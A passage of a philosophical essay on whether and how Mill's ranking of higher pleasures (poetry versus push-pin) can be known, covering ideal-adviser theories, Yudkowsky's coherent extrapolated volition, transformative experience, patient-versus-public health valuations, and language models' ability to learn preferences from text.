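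In the *amnesia* procedure, the adviser forgets each life before starting the next and gets all her memories back at the end. This lets her experience each life as it would really be. As the carpenter, she thinks no evening could be better than one spent playing push-pin. But once her memories return, she compares the lives as someone who is neither the carpenter nor the scholar. Remembering the poetry, she may now see her contentment with push-pin as ignorance, or she may remember her friends' laughter and find the scholar's evenings lonely. Leaving her memories erased would be no better, since she would then know only the last life. Sobel also worries that the process might drive her insane.

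Suppose the carpenter would have rated her own life at 8 and the scholar would have rated hers at 7, but the adviser, who remembers both lives, rates the carpenter's at 5 and the scholar's at 9. The adviser may have corrected the carpenter's mistake, or she may no longer be able to see what was good about the carpenter's life, and we can't tell which from the procedure.

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, makes a related argument about the adviser's character. Norlin (1995), in a review, illustrates it with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Fully appreciating either life requires being a certain sort of person, and an adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own with which to prefer one. Sobel, quoted in Murphy (1999), similarly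 says that the limitations full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Norlin objects that Rosati has shown only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible, and the objection seems right.

How much this matters for Mill depends on what he was ranking. Many people both read poetry and play games, and they can compare an hour of each without amnesia. The difficulty is much greater if Mill was ranking whole modes of existence, as Beaumont thinks, because nobody can both love reading and never have wished to read.

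### Why Martha should listen

Even if the adviser reaches a verdict, Martha may not care about it. Rosati holds that a person's good has to connect with what she cares about, and a fully informed adviser may care about quite different things. As Norlin puts it, a person who hates chocolate need not order a chocolate pie just because some imaginary chocolate-obsessed self wants her to. Martha might say that a woman who quotes sonnets isn't really her. Becoming informed could also give the adviser traits Martha would find repugnant, such as contempt for her friends.

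Shemmer notes that Rosati is unsure how strong this objection is. Rosati allows that the adviser may have authority as long as the adviser speaks to the concerns that led the person to want a wider view. Beaulieu (1997), in *The Normative Authority of Our Fully Informed Judgments*, replies that a person's motives include her ideals about what kind of person to be. If Martha has always admired people who can recite verse, an adviser who reads speaks for something Martha already cares about. The reply doesn't help if Martha has no such ideal.

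Sobel also worries that the adviser, after living far better lives, may see Martha's life as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that Martha would be better off dead. That judgement would reflect the contrast with the better lives, and might have little to do with how good Martha's life is.

The same distortion could affect the refusals that Mill relied on. People typically weigh a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as heavily as an equal gain. Suppose someone offers a scholar a life of push-pin worth 15 units in exchange for her life of poetry worth 10. If losses count double, giving up poetry feels like losing 20, so she refuses. But a push-pin player offered the opposite trade would feel a loss of 30 for a gain of 10 and would refuse too, so neither refusal shows which life is higher.

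### Knowing less, or asking several advisers

Campbell keeps the amnesia procedure but asks the adviser an easier question. The adviser compares two lives at a time, as often as she likes, and reports only which one felt more satisfying. A life gets two points for a win and one for a tie. Suppose she can't tell whether the scholar's life was more satisfying than a librarian's, or the librarian's more than the carpenter's, but is sure that the scholar's was more satisfying than the carpenter's. The scholar then scores 3, the librarian 2 and the carpenter 1, so the scoring ranks even the lives that she couldn't tell apart.

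This partly answers Sobel, because the adviser needn't weigh every life at once, and her new tastes may interfere less when she reports how a life felt than when she says which she prefers. It works only if, as Campbell assumes, there is a fact about which life was more satisfying. It also doesn't answer Mill's question about which pleasures are higher in kind. Campbell allows that the most satisfying life open to someone might be a serial killer's, and that the person's adviser might not want them to live it. Bentham could accept a ranking by felt satisfaction, which would not show that poetry is a higher pleasure.

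Another option is to limit what the adviser knows. Norlin suggests that "full information" could mean everything the person is *capable* of knowing, and thinks Rosati might accept this. (Fumagalli's informed preferences are similarly modest.) The adviser would remain recognisably Martha and wouldn't have to live incompatible lives, which answers much of Sobel's and Rosati's objections. It does not answer Velleman's, because someone still has to decide how to present the facts. And if Martha couldn't come to appreciate poetry without turning into someone else, her adviser wouldn't know what that was like either, and would have to guess or rely on what someone who appreciates poetry told her.

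Murphy retreats further, to a theory on which a person's good depends on her actual desires. This removes the adviser and the problems about presentation, viewpoint and authority that came with her. It can still explain why the poisoned drink is bad for the thirsty person, since she really wants water. But Martha has no desire to read, so the theory gives no basis for saying she is missing a higher satisfaction.

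A researcher could also consult several advisers. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* adapts a proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Many versions of Martha, developed from different starting points and along different paths, form a parliament where they vote and make trades. No member has to live more than one life, so none needs amnesia. Voting also settles disagreements between Martha's advisers at different ages, which Sobel called the problem of too many voices. But the parliament might still decide that Martha would be better off dead, and no member would have the experience to compare her own life with all the others. If most of the possible lives would drive Martha insane, a parliament chosen at random could also be mostly insane.

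The ranking depends on who the members are. If one carpenter and one scholar each vote for their own life, they tie. With two more scholars, the scholar's life wins by 3 to 1, although nobody has learned anything new about it. The members might also trade votes and agree that Martha should work as a carpenter and join a reading group, which could be excellent advice but would not rank the two lives. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* identifies the underlying problem, which is that if we use a preference to break the tie between two lives, we still have to decide which preference to use.

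### Having an AI system work it out

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI should carry out an idealisation of this kind for all of humanity. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred decides to take box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but his *volition* is for box B, where the diamond actually is.

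The AI would start with information about each person's mind, which might be a complete readout of the brain or an approximate model. It would then work out what the person would decide if they knew what the AI knows about the world, could consider more arguments, and had better self-knowledge and self-control. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, calls it far too difficult for a first attempt at advanced AI.

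Ratings and pairwise choices would at most help to build the model of someone's mind. A brain readout might show whether Martha avoids poetry classes because she dislikes poetry or because she is embarrassed, which her choices leave unclear. But someone would still have to decide which parts of her mind are values and which are errors. In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky accepts that it isn't simple to get coherent values from an accurate but messy model of how a person decides. Edelman and colleagues' 2025 criticism of purified preferences applies here too.

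*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* points out that CEV has a different purpose from the philosophers' theories. Those theories define what is good for a person, so they have to give the right answer in every case. CEV is a way for an AI system to find out what people value, and it can work despite some mistakes. Rosati's argument that a perfect adviser is incoherent is therefore a less serious problem for CEV.

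Yudkowsky has terms for several of the other difficulties that carry over. *Spread* is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated volition is. If Martha would love poetry after one teacher and hate it after another, the spread is wide, which is Velleman's problem in another form. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when she would want a book whenever she was playing and a game whenever she was reading. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to her present self, which is close to Rosati's worry. The distance is short if Martha would join a reading group once she learned it was free, and much longer if she would give up carpentry for poetry only after ten years of study.

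Yudkowsky wants the AI system to stop or ask for help rather than guess when spread and muddle are too great. He also thinks distance should weaken a recommendation much more than a warning. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. The AI system shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have. This is sensible caution about how to act, but a researcher can't use it to determine where cheesecake or poetry ranks.

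In a separate comment on the same post, Yudkowsky replies to Sobel that the right judgement about a life isn't necessarily the one a person would make after living it. A heroin addict may think heroin is a great idea, but that is no reason to give it to him. Yudkowsky would prefer that a person use her current values to judge accurate predictions of her future experiences, though he admits he hasn't fully solved the problem. This avoids both the serial and the amnesia procedures, but it drops Mill's requirement that judges have experienced both of the pleasures they compare. Martha, for example, would judge her future enjoyment of poetry by standards she formed without ever having read any.

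He would also have the AI system convert feelings about gains and losses into consistent values for outcomes. In the earlier example, the scholar and the push-pin player would then both compare 15 with 10 and choose push-pin. The scholar's refusal, which looked like evidence for poetry, would turn out to come from her aversion to loss.

Yudkowsky doesn't want to combine people's volitions by simple majority vote, and thinks a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Arbital suggests that a parliament like Bostrom's could take strength of preference into account. In a note added in 2023, however, Yudkowsky accepts Thomas Cederborg's criticism of the parliament's original version. In that version, members bargain knowing that if they fail to agree, one of them will be chosen at random as dictator. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell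 for everyone else, and the other 99% value a good future at 1 and hell at −100. For the 99%, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, so they would do better to give the 1% control of all resources in return for being spared.

The AI system is supposed not to interfere where people's extrapolated volitions differ. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want it to prevent human extinction, but people might never agree on pizza toppings, so it shouldn't interfere with those. If almost everyone's extrapolated self preferred poetry to push-pin, as Mill would have expected, that preference would be part of CEV. If not, the AI system would treat the choice like that of a pizza topping and wouldn't interfere with Martha's game.

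## The objection that only the experienced can know the ranking

Yudkowsky's AI system would have to work out how good poetry could be for Martha without ever having enjoyed a poem. A researcher may be in the same position, since someone who has never read for pleasure can still collect other people's ratings. According to the *access objection*, neither of them can succeed:

1. Knowing that one satisfaction outranks another requires experience of both.
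2. The learner, whether a person or a computer model, lacks that experience.
3. So the learner cannot know the ranking, however much preference data it has.

Mill counts only the preferences of people who know both pleasures, but he need not agree with the objection, because other people might still learn what these judges decided. He also says that there is no appeal from the judges' verdict, which would be an odd thing to tell his readers if only the judges could know it.

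### What the learner lacks

The objection is hard to assess because "knowing the ranking" could mean several things:

- *Knowing what it is like* means being acquainted with how it feels to read a good poem or win a game of push-pin.
- *Grasping why* means seeing what it is about poetry that puts it above push-pin.
- *Knowing that* poetry ranks above push-pin means having the right answer and good grounds for it.

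The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* discusses a thought experiment by Frank Jackson that helps distinguish knowing what an experience is like from knowing how people rank it. Mary is a scientist who has learned all about colour from inside a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. But suppose that before leaving she reads a well-run survey in which nearly everyone who has seen sunsets both in colour and in grey prefers colour. She then knows which kind of sunset people prefer. She may even know some of their reasons, such as that the colours look warm, though she can hardly see why those reasons are compelling.

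David Lewis held that Mary gains only abilities when she leaves the room, such as being able to imagine and recognise red. If he was right, the survey didn't leave out any fact about the ranking. Even if he was wrong, the fact Mary missed was about how red looks, and she could still have known where people rank it.

The objection's first premise is close to a truism if "knowing the ranking" includes knowing what both satisfactions are like. It is also fairly plausible if the phrase means understanding why one is higher. But it needs an argument if the phrase means only knowing *that* one is higher. A person can know that one stranger is taller than another without having seen either of them. So even if the ranking is a fact about how two experiences feel, it doesn't follow that nobody can know it without knowing the feelings.

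### Paul's argument and Cath's reply

The philosopher L. A. Paul makes the best-known argument for the importance of experience in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. She calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if a person can learn what it is like only by having it, and *personally transformative* if it changes the person's core preferences. Her main example, having a first child, is both.

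Someone deciding whether to become a parent might try to compare the *subjective value* of the two lives, meaning the value of what it is like to live them. Cath (2022), in *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection*, reduces Paul's case against this to two premises. You can know what it is like to be a parent only if you have been one, and you can estimate the subjective value of being a parent, even roughly, only if you know what it is like. So only parents can estimate it. This argument looks very like the access objection if we replace parenthood with poetry.

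Cath replies that "know what it is like" changes meaning between the premises, because such knowledge comes in grades. For example, a soldier who has been to war has *gold* knowledge of war, and someone who has only read a book about combat has *bronze*. An ambulance officer who reads the same book and recognises in it some of her own experience with injured people in shock has *silver*. The first premise is true only of gold knowledge. The conclusion follows only if the second premise also requires gold knowledge, and Cath doubts that such knowledge is necessary in most of Paul's examples.

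Cath supports this with an argument about imagination. Stephanie has often been on holiday to the Isle of Skye, and Paul accepts that she can judge whether another trip would be worthwhile by imagining it. But her imagined trip is a poor copy of a real one. Even picturing a familiar face leaves out a lot of what one sees when looking at it. Cath argues that if a rough model built from past holidays is good enough, one built from similar experiences and other people's accounts could in principle be good enough too. This seems right, though it leaves open how similar the experiences must be.

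Sometimes a person's past experiences are not similar enough to the new one. Paul describes a blind saxophonist who has one chance at an operation that would let him see, and Cath concedes that nothing the man has heard or touched would let him estimate the value of seeing a sunset. Martha is much better placed with poetry. She knows songs, jokes and the stories her friends tell over the game, so a reader's description of poetry could give her silver knowledge.

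A defender of Paul could answer that, whatever else Martha has felt, she lacks the one part of reading that makes it valuable. Cath considers this reply in the case of parenthood and points out that even special feelings resemble others. A childless woman who has looked after a younger brother knows something about a parent's love. Likewise, Martha may once have heard a line in a song that put her own feelings into words. But if Mill is right that poetry gives a different *kind* of satisfaction from the ones she knows, we should expect resemblance to help least here.

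Paul's argument does not challenge knowledge of the ranking. According to the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020), she accepts that someone could have overwhelming evidence from other people that they would be happy with a transformed life. She objects that a choice based on such evidence would not be authentic, because the chooser would not understand from the inside what she was choosing. Villiger (2024), in a survey also titled *Transformative Experience*, notes that on Paul's view the choice would still be inauthentic if the chooser miraculously knew the subjective value without imagining the life. This concern about authenticity may be a good reason for Martha to want more than the judges' word before she changes how she spends her evenings, but it gives a researcher who only wants to record the ranking no reason to doubt what the judges report.

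### What a listener must know about the judges

To learn the ranking from other people's reports, Martha needs reason to think that they have enjoyed both poetry and push-pin, that they are sincere, and that by "better" they don't just mean "more respectable". She can look for evidence of this without reading a poem. She is also well placed to tell whether a professor who claims to enjoy push-pin really does.

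Those grounds are enough if the judges' preferences constitute the ranking. If the preferences are only evidence for it, she also needs to know how reliable the judges are and whether they reached their opinions independently. Suppose she starts with no opinion, thinks each judge has a 70% chance of preferring whichever satisfaction is higher, and hears that all ten judges prefer poetry. If the judges are independent, the odds that poetry is higher are (0.7/0.3)^10, or about 4,800 to 1. If all ten absorbed the taste of the same teacher, they count as one judge and the odds are only 7 to 3.

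Nothing in the ten reports supports the figure of 70%, but reading poetry wouldn't establish it either. A person who takes up poetry learns what she prefers, but not how often preferences like hers are correct.

The philosopher Sarah Moss has raised a different doubt about testimony, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with childbirth. Suppose half of the people who give birth call it miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who can't rule out that she will decline one doesn't know that her own chance is 50%. Martha faces this difficulty if she wants to predict whether *she* would come to prefer poetry, because she may differ from the judges in some way that matters. It is less of an obstacle to knowing Mill's ranking, which depends on what almost all competent judges prefer. For that, she needs to know that the judges she has heard from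 are typical of competent judges, whether or not they are typical of people like her. (The tendency of people who like poetry to keep reading it makes even this hard to establish.)

It is harder to learn from reports *why* poetry ranks where it does. A judge might say that a poem made her grief feel less lonely. Martha can believe and repeat this without knowing which other poems would do the same.

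### Predicting enjoyment from a stranger's report

Psychologists have tested whether people can learn from someone else's report what an experience will be like for them. In Gilbert and colleagues' *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (2009), female undergraduates predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some saw the man's photograph and a profile listing details such as his height, hometown and favourite book. Others saw only another woman's report of how much she had enjoyed a date with him, which Time describes as a rating from 1 to 100. After predicting, each woman received the information she had missed, so all of them had the same information before the date.

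According to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, another woman's rating halved the gap between predicted and actual enjoyment. The experiment was small, with 33 women according to press accounts and 25 according to the paper's abstract. There were eight men, so eight of the women probably went first and supplied the ratings, which would explain the difference.

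In a second experiment, 88 students each wrote a story that they thought would show which of three personality types they had. All of them were told they had the unflattering type. Beforehand, half had predicted their reaction from full descriptions of the types, and half from a report of how one other student had felt on getting the unflattering type. Predictions based on the report had 63% less error.

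Although another woman's report was the better guide in the dating experiment, 84% of the women thought that the profile and photograph would help them more in predicting a future date. These results fit the philosopher Nomy Arpaly's suggestion that people often reject testimony because they overrate their own imaginations. Gilbert's team later replicated the findings in Korea, and according to a National Science Foundation grant summary, reports from strangers were as useful as reports from friends.

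So a person can learn how enjoyable an experience will be from a single number given by a stranger. Applying this to Mill's ranking is harder. The women already knew what it was like to chat to a stranger, so their experience was closer to silver than bronze. They were also predicting how much they would enjoy it, which is Bentham's measure rather than Mill's. A smaller error may still be too large to rank two pleasures. If a judge would rate their enjoyment of poetry at 60 and push-pin at 55, reducing the typical error from 20 points to 10 leaves the order in doubt.

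The method works because people mostly like the same things. Gilbert told Harvard Magazine, in *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010), that if two random people each ranked all human experiences, their lists would overlap by 99%. This was a guess, and easy cases, such as preferring a weekend in Paris to a blow on the head, probably account for much of the overlap. Even if two people agreed on 99% of the pairs among a thousand experiences, they would disagree on about 5,000 pairs, and poetry and push-pin could easily be among them.

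A meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli (2022), in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, compared people's predictions of their happiness after transformative events, such as a serious illness, and ordinary ones, such as a football match. The predictions were inaccurate for both and no worse for the transformative events. Mathony and Messerli take this to refute Paul's claim that transformative experiences are especially hard to imagine. Cath notes that Paul could deny that predicting happiness is the same as imagining what a life is like. The shared inaccuracy matters more for the access objection, because if people's imaginations are unreliable even for familiar kinds of event, they have all the more reason to listen to someone who has been through one.

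### Patients and the public

Health economists need to know how bad various illnesses are, and they have long argued about whether to ask patients or the public. The debate has produced a large body of evidence on whether experience changes people's valuations.

One common method is the *time trade-off*. A person compares ten years with an illness to a shorter time in full health. If eight healthy years seem just as good, the illness gets a value of 0.8. Yvette Peeters and Anne Stiggelbout combined 30 studies that used this or similar methods with both patients and non-patients (in Peeters, 2011, *Mind the gap*). Patients gave higher values, but the average difference was small (0.20 standard deviations).

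The difference was much larger when patients valued their own health (0.67) than when both groups valued a written description (0.14). On the time trade-off, patients' values for their own health were 0.24 higher, or about 2.4 years in ten, although only three estimates support that figure. When both groups valued a description, the difference was 0.02. Patients therefore differed from the public mainly in how they valued the lives they were living, and most didn't seem to know some general truth about illness that the public lacked.

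Even the small overall difference is disputed. *A meta-analysis demonstrates no significant differences between patient and population preferences* reached the opposite conclusion from 33 articles and 78 estimates. Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011), in *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, suspect that most of the reported differences come from the measurement methods.

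Where patients do give higher values, one explanation is that they know better than healthy people what their condition is like. According to Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025), people asked how happy a blind person is tend to imagine *becoming* blind instead of *being* blind. They picture the shock and leave out the years that follow.

The main rival explanation is adaptation. Patients get used to their condition, and they may also lower their standards, so they give the same day a higher score than they would have before. Adaptation can make a life better, and when it does, outsiders who ignore it are mistaken. But a patient who values her life more highly because she has adapted may not have learned anything about how it compares with being healthy.

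A study of colostomies, which divert the bowel to an opening in the abdomen, suggests that people who have experienced the same two conditions can still disagree about their value. *Misremembering colostomies?* (Smith, Sherriff and colleagues, 2006) reports a survey of 195 patients, 100 of whom had since had the operation reversed, and 567 members of the public. Former patients valued life with a colostomy much lower than current patients did, and about as low as the public did. Former patients had lived both with and without a colostomy, and presumably so had most current patients, so both groups would pass a test of exposure despite their disagreement.

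Smith and colleagues suspect that former patients had forgotten what their lives had been like and relied on a theory of how bad a colostomy must be. If so, having had an experience doesn't guarantee knowing its value later. The current patients' values may also have been too high because they had adapted, or the two groups may have differed from the start.

*Happily hopeless* (Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2009), a later study by some of the same researchers, followed new colostomy patients for six months. Patients with permanent colostomies adapted, but those expecting a reversal did not. Both groups had the same chance to learn what a colostomy is like, so better knowledge is a poor explanation of why only one group became happier.

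Adaptation can't explain everything, however. Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005), in *A reversal in the public/patient discrepancy*, found that people in pain gave it lower values than people without pain did. Adaptation would have raised the patients' values, so experience seems to have taught them how bad pain is. The researchers had expected this result because pain has few outward signs and outsiders easily underestimate it.

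A lifelong reader may value poetry highly because she knows how good it is, or because years of reading have shaped her to want what it provides. A researcher could try to distinguish these explanations by following people who stop reading. If their high opinion of poetry came from adaptation, it should fade as they get used to other things, whereas an opinion based on knowledge should last unless they forget. But Mill expects the capacity for higher pleasures to die without use, so he would also predict fading. The researcher would therefore also have to test whether these people could still enjoy a poem.

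These studies support the access objection less than they may appear to. Where members of the public went wrong, they did so by relying on imagination, without having been told how patients valued the same conditions. On one type of rating scale, professionals and relatives gave values much like those of patients, and Peeters and Stiggelbout think this is probably because both groups had spent time with patients. The comparison included only six estimates, but it suggests that people can learn from someone else's experience without sharing it.

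### Where there is nobody to ask

Reports can't help if nobody has had both experiences. Suppose deaf signers choose sign-language poetry over chess at odds of 4 to 1, hearing people choose orchestral music over chess at 2 to 1, and nobody knows both the poetry and the music. A Bradley-Terry model will use chess as a link and predict that people would choose the poetry over the music at 2 to 1. This assumes that chess has the same value for both groups. If hearing people enjoy chess more, the music might be better than the poetry, and no recorded choice could reveal it.

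Some pairs of lives, such as those of Sobel's scholar and the carpenter who never wished to read, can't have an experienced judge even in principle. If preferences constitute the ranking, there may be no ranking of these lives to know. If preferences are only evidence of the ranking, one life may still be higher, but we can't use Mill's test to find out which.

Sometimes a person can have both experiences, but the second changes her standards. Suppose Martha would now score push-pin 8 and poetry 3, but after a year of reading would score them 5 and 9. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes using evidence about a person's likely future values in such a choice, which requires deciding how much weight to give those values. If the later scores get weight *w* and the present ones 1 − *w*, poetry scores higher overall when *w* is above 5/9, or about 0.56. But Martha may use the scale differently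 after the year. Doubling her later scores to 10 and 18 wouldn't change her later preferences, but it would lower the threshold to about 0.38. The International Encyclopedia of Ethics reports a similar criticism, that averages across different sets of values are mathematically ill-defined. Lack of experience is therefore not the obstacle, since living through the year wouldn't help Martha choose the weight.

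When experienced judges disagree, a learner's lack of experience is not the main difficulty. If 60 of 100 competent judges prefer poetry and 40 prefer push-pin, a learner who takes up both activities becomes the 101st judge. She perhaps gains some idea of what the others mean, but she still has to explain why 40 people with the same experience disagree with the other 60. An outsider who knows more about the 100 people may be better able to explain it.

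The objection is strongest when a learner has to rank something entirely new. People can often reason from similar cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by Zimmerman and Ullman on how people decide whether to try unfamiliar things. Someone who has never seen a yellow grape can expect it to taste something like green and red ones. But a satisfaction from a new sense might not resemble anything familiar. A Bradley-Terry model has no basis for scoring an option that appears in no comparisons. If the researcher penalises large scores, the penalty alone will place the new option in the middle of the ranking. This lack of data can be short-lived, since the first few people to try the new satisfaction can report on it.

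### How much of each method survives

The objection is weakest against pairwise comparisons. The judges must have experienced both options, but the researcher who fits the model need not have experienced either. The method fails only when there are no such judges.

The objection limits ratings more. A poet and a push-pin player can each rate their own activity even if neither has tried the other, so ratings exist for pairs that nobody could compare. But as the patients' valuations suggest, people rate their lives by standards that those lives may have shaped. Putting the poet's 9 above the player's 7 assumes that their standards match, which neither of them can check. Ratings by people who know both activities largely avoid this difficulty.

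Reflective interviews provide mixed evidence. A judge's first-hand account of why she reads is the best evidence here for understanding why poetry ranks where it does. However, the votes in Klingefjord and colleagues' trial show what sounds wise to readers, many of whom had only silver or bronze knowledge.

The objection is most damaging to the ideal-adviser theory. The adviser's authority comes from knowing every life from the inside, and nobody who tries to work out her verdict has that knowledge. A philosopher who imagines her choosing poetry is relying on their own imagination. One could predict her verdict from the reports of people who have lived the various lives, but then the evidence comes from the reports and the adviser adds little. The objection defeats the theory as a way of finding out which lives are good, though the theory could still be true as an account of what makes them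 good.

### A language model that has only read about it

Language models are trained on many descriptions of poems and games but, as far as anyone knows, have enjoyed neither. Researchers have begun to measure how much these models can learn from text alone.

Language models can learn quite a lot about feelings. Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, report close agreement between models' ratings and people's. Sensation seems harder. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) describes a study in which text-only models' ratings of words came closest to people's on features unrelated to the senses or movement, and fell short on sensory and motor ones. Training on images as well may not be enough to close this gap. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) tested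 models on knowledge that people get through their bodies, partly with 1,047 sentences containing sensory adjectives. Models that could process images had no clear advantage over the text models they were built from.

If this pattern extends to pleasures, it is a problem for using such a model to test Mill. His lower pleasures are those of mere sensation, so a text-trained model would have its poorest information about the pleasures it was supposed to rank below the others, like the professor who hasn't played a silly game since childhood. The texts probably also favor the higher pleasures, because people who love poetry write about it more than push-pin players write about push-pin. Still, rating how strongly a word relates to touch is very different from judging how good a massage is, and newer models may do better.

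The evidence on trade-offs is mixed. In *Simulating and Analysing Human Survey Responses with Large Language Models*, Wang and Pawlak (2025) had models predict people's answers to surveys about hypothetical energy choices, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, averaged 77% accuracy. But a model can predict most choices correctly and still get the exchange rate wrong. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* cites a 2026 paper by Brand and colleagues, who used models' answers to estimate how much people would pay for things. The estimates sometimes resembled those from human studies, but they were often inaccurate, and a few had the wrong sign. With poetry and push-pin, a wrong sign could imply that people would pay to have less poetry. Brand and colleagues recommend using such answers to supplement human data, not to replace it.

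To test fairly whether a model can predict a ranking, a researcher could remove every comparison of poetry with push-pin from its training data, ask it which activity competent judges prefer, and then ask some judges. Repeating this for many pairs would show how far to trust the model on a pair that nobody has checked. If the model were reliable, a researcher could learn from it *that* poetry ranks higher, much as Mary learns from her survey.

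Testing whether the model understands why a judge prefers poetry to push-pin would require changing the details of the choice. For example, the judge might only half understand the poem's language, or the game might be her last with a dying friend. Someone who sees what makes poetry valuable to her should usually be able to tell which changes would reverse her preference. A model that got these cases right would have learned much more than a list of verdicts. But it might have got them right by matching each case to similar ones in its training data, and the reasons it gave might be ones that judges had written down. Success would be some evidence that the model understood the preference, but almost no evidence that it knew what reading a poem is like.
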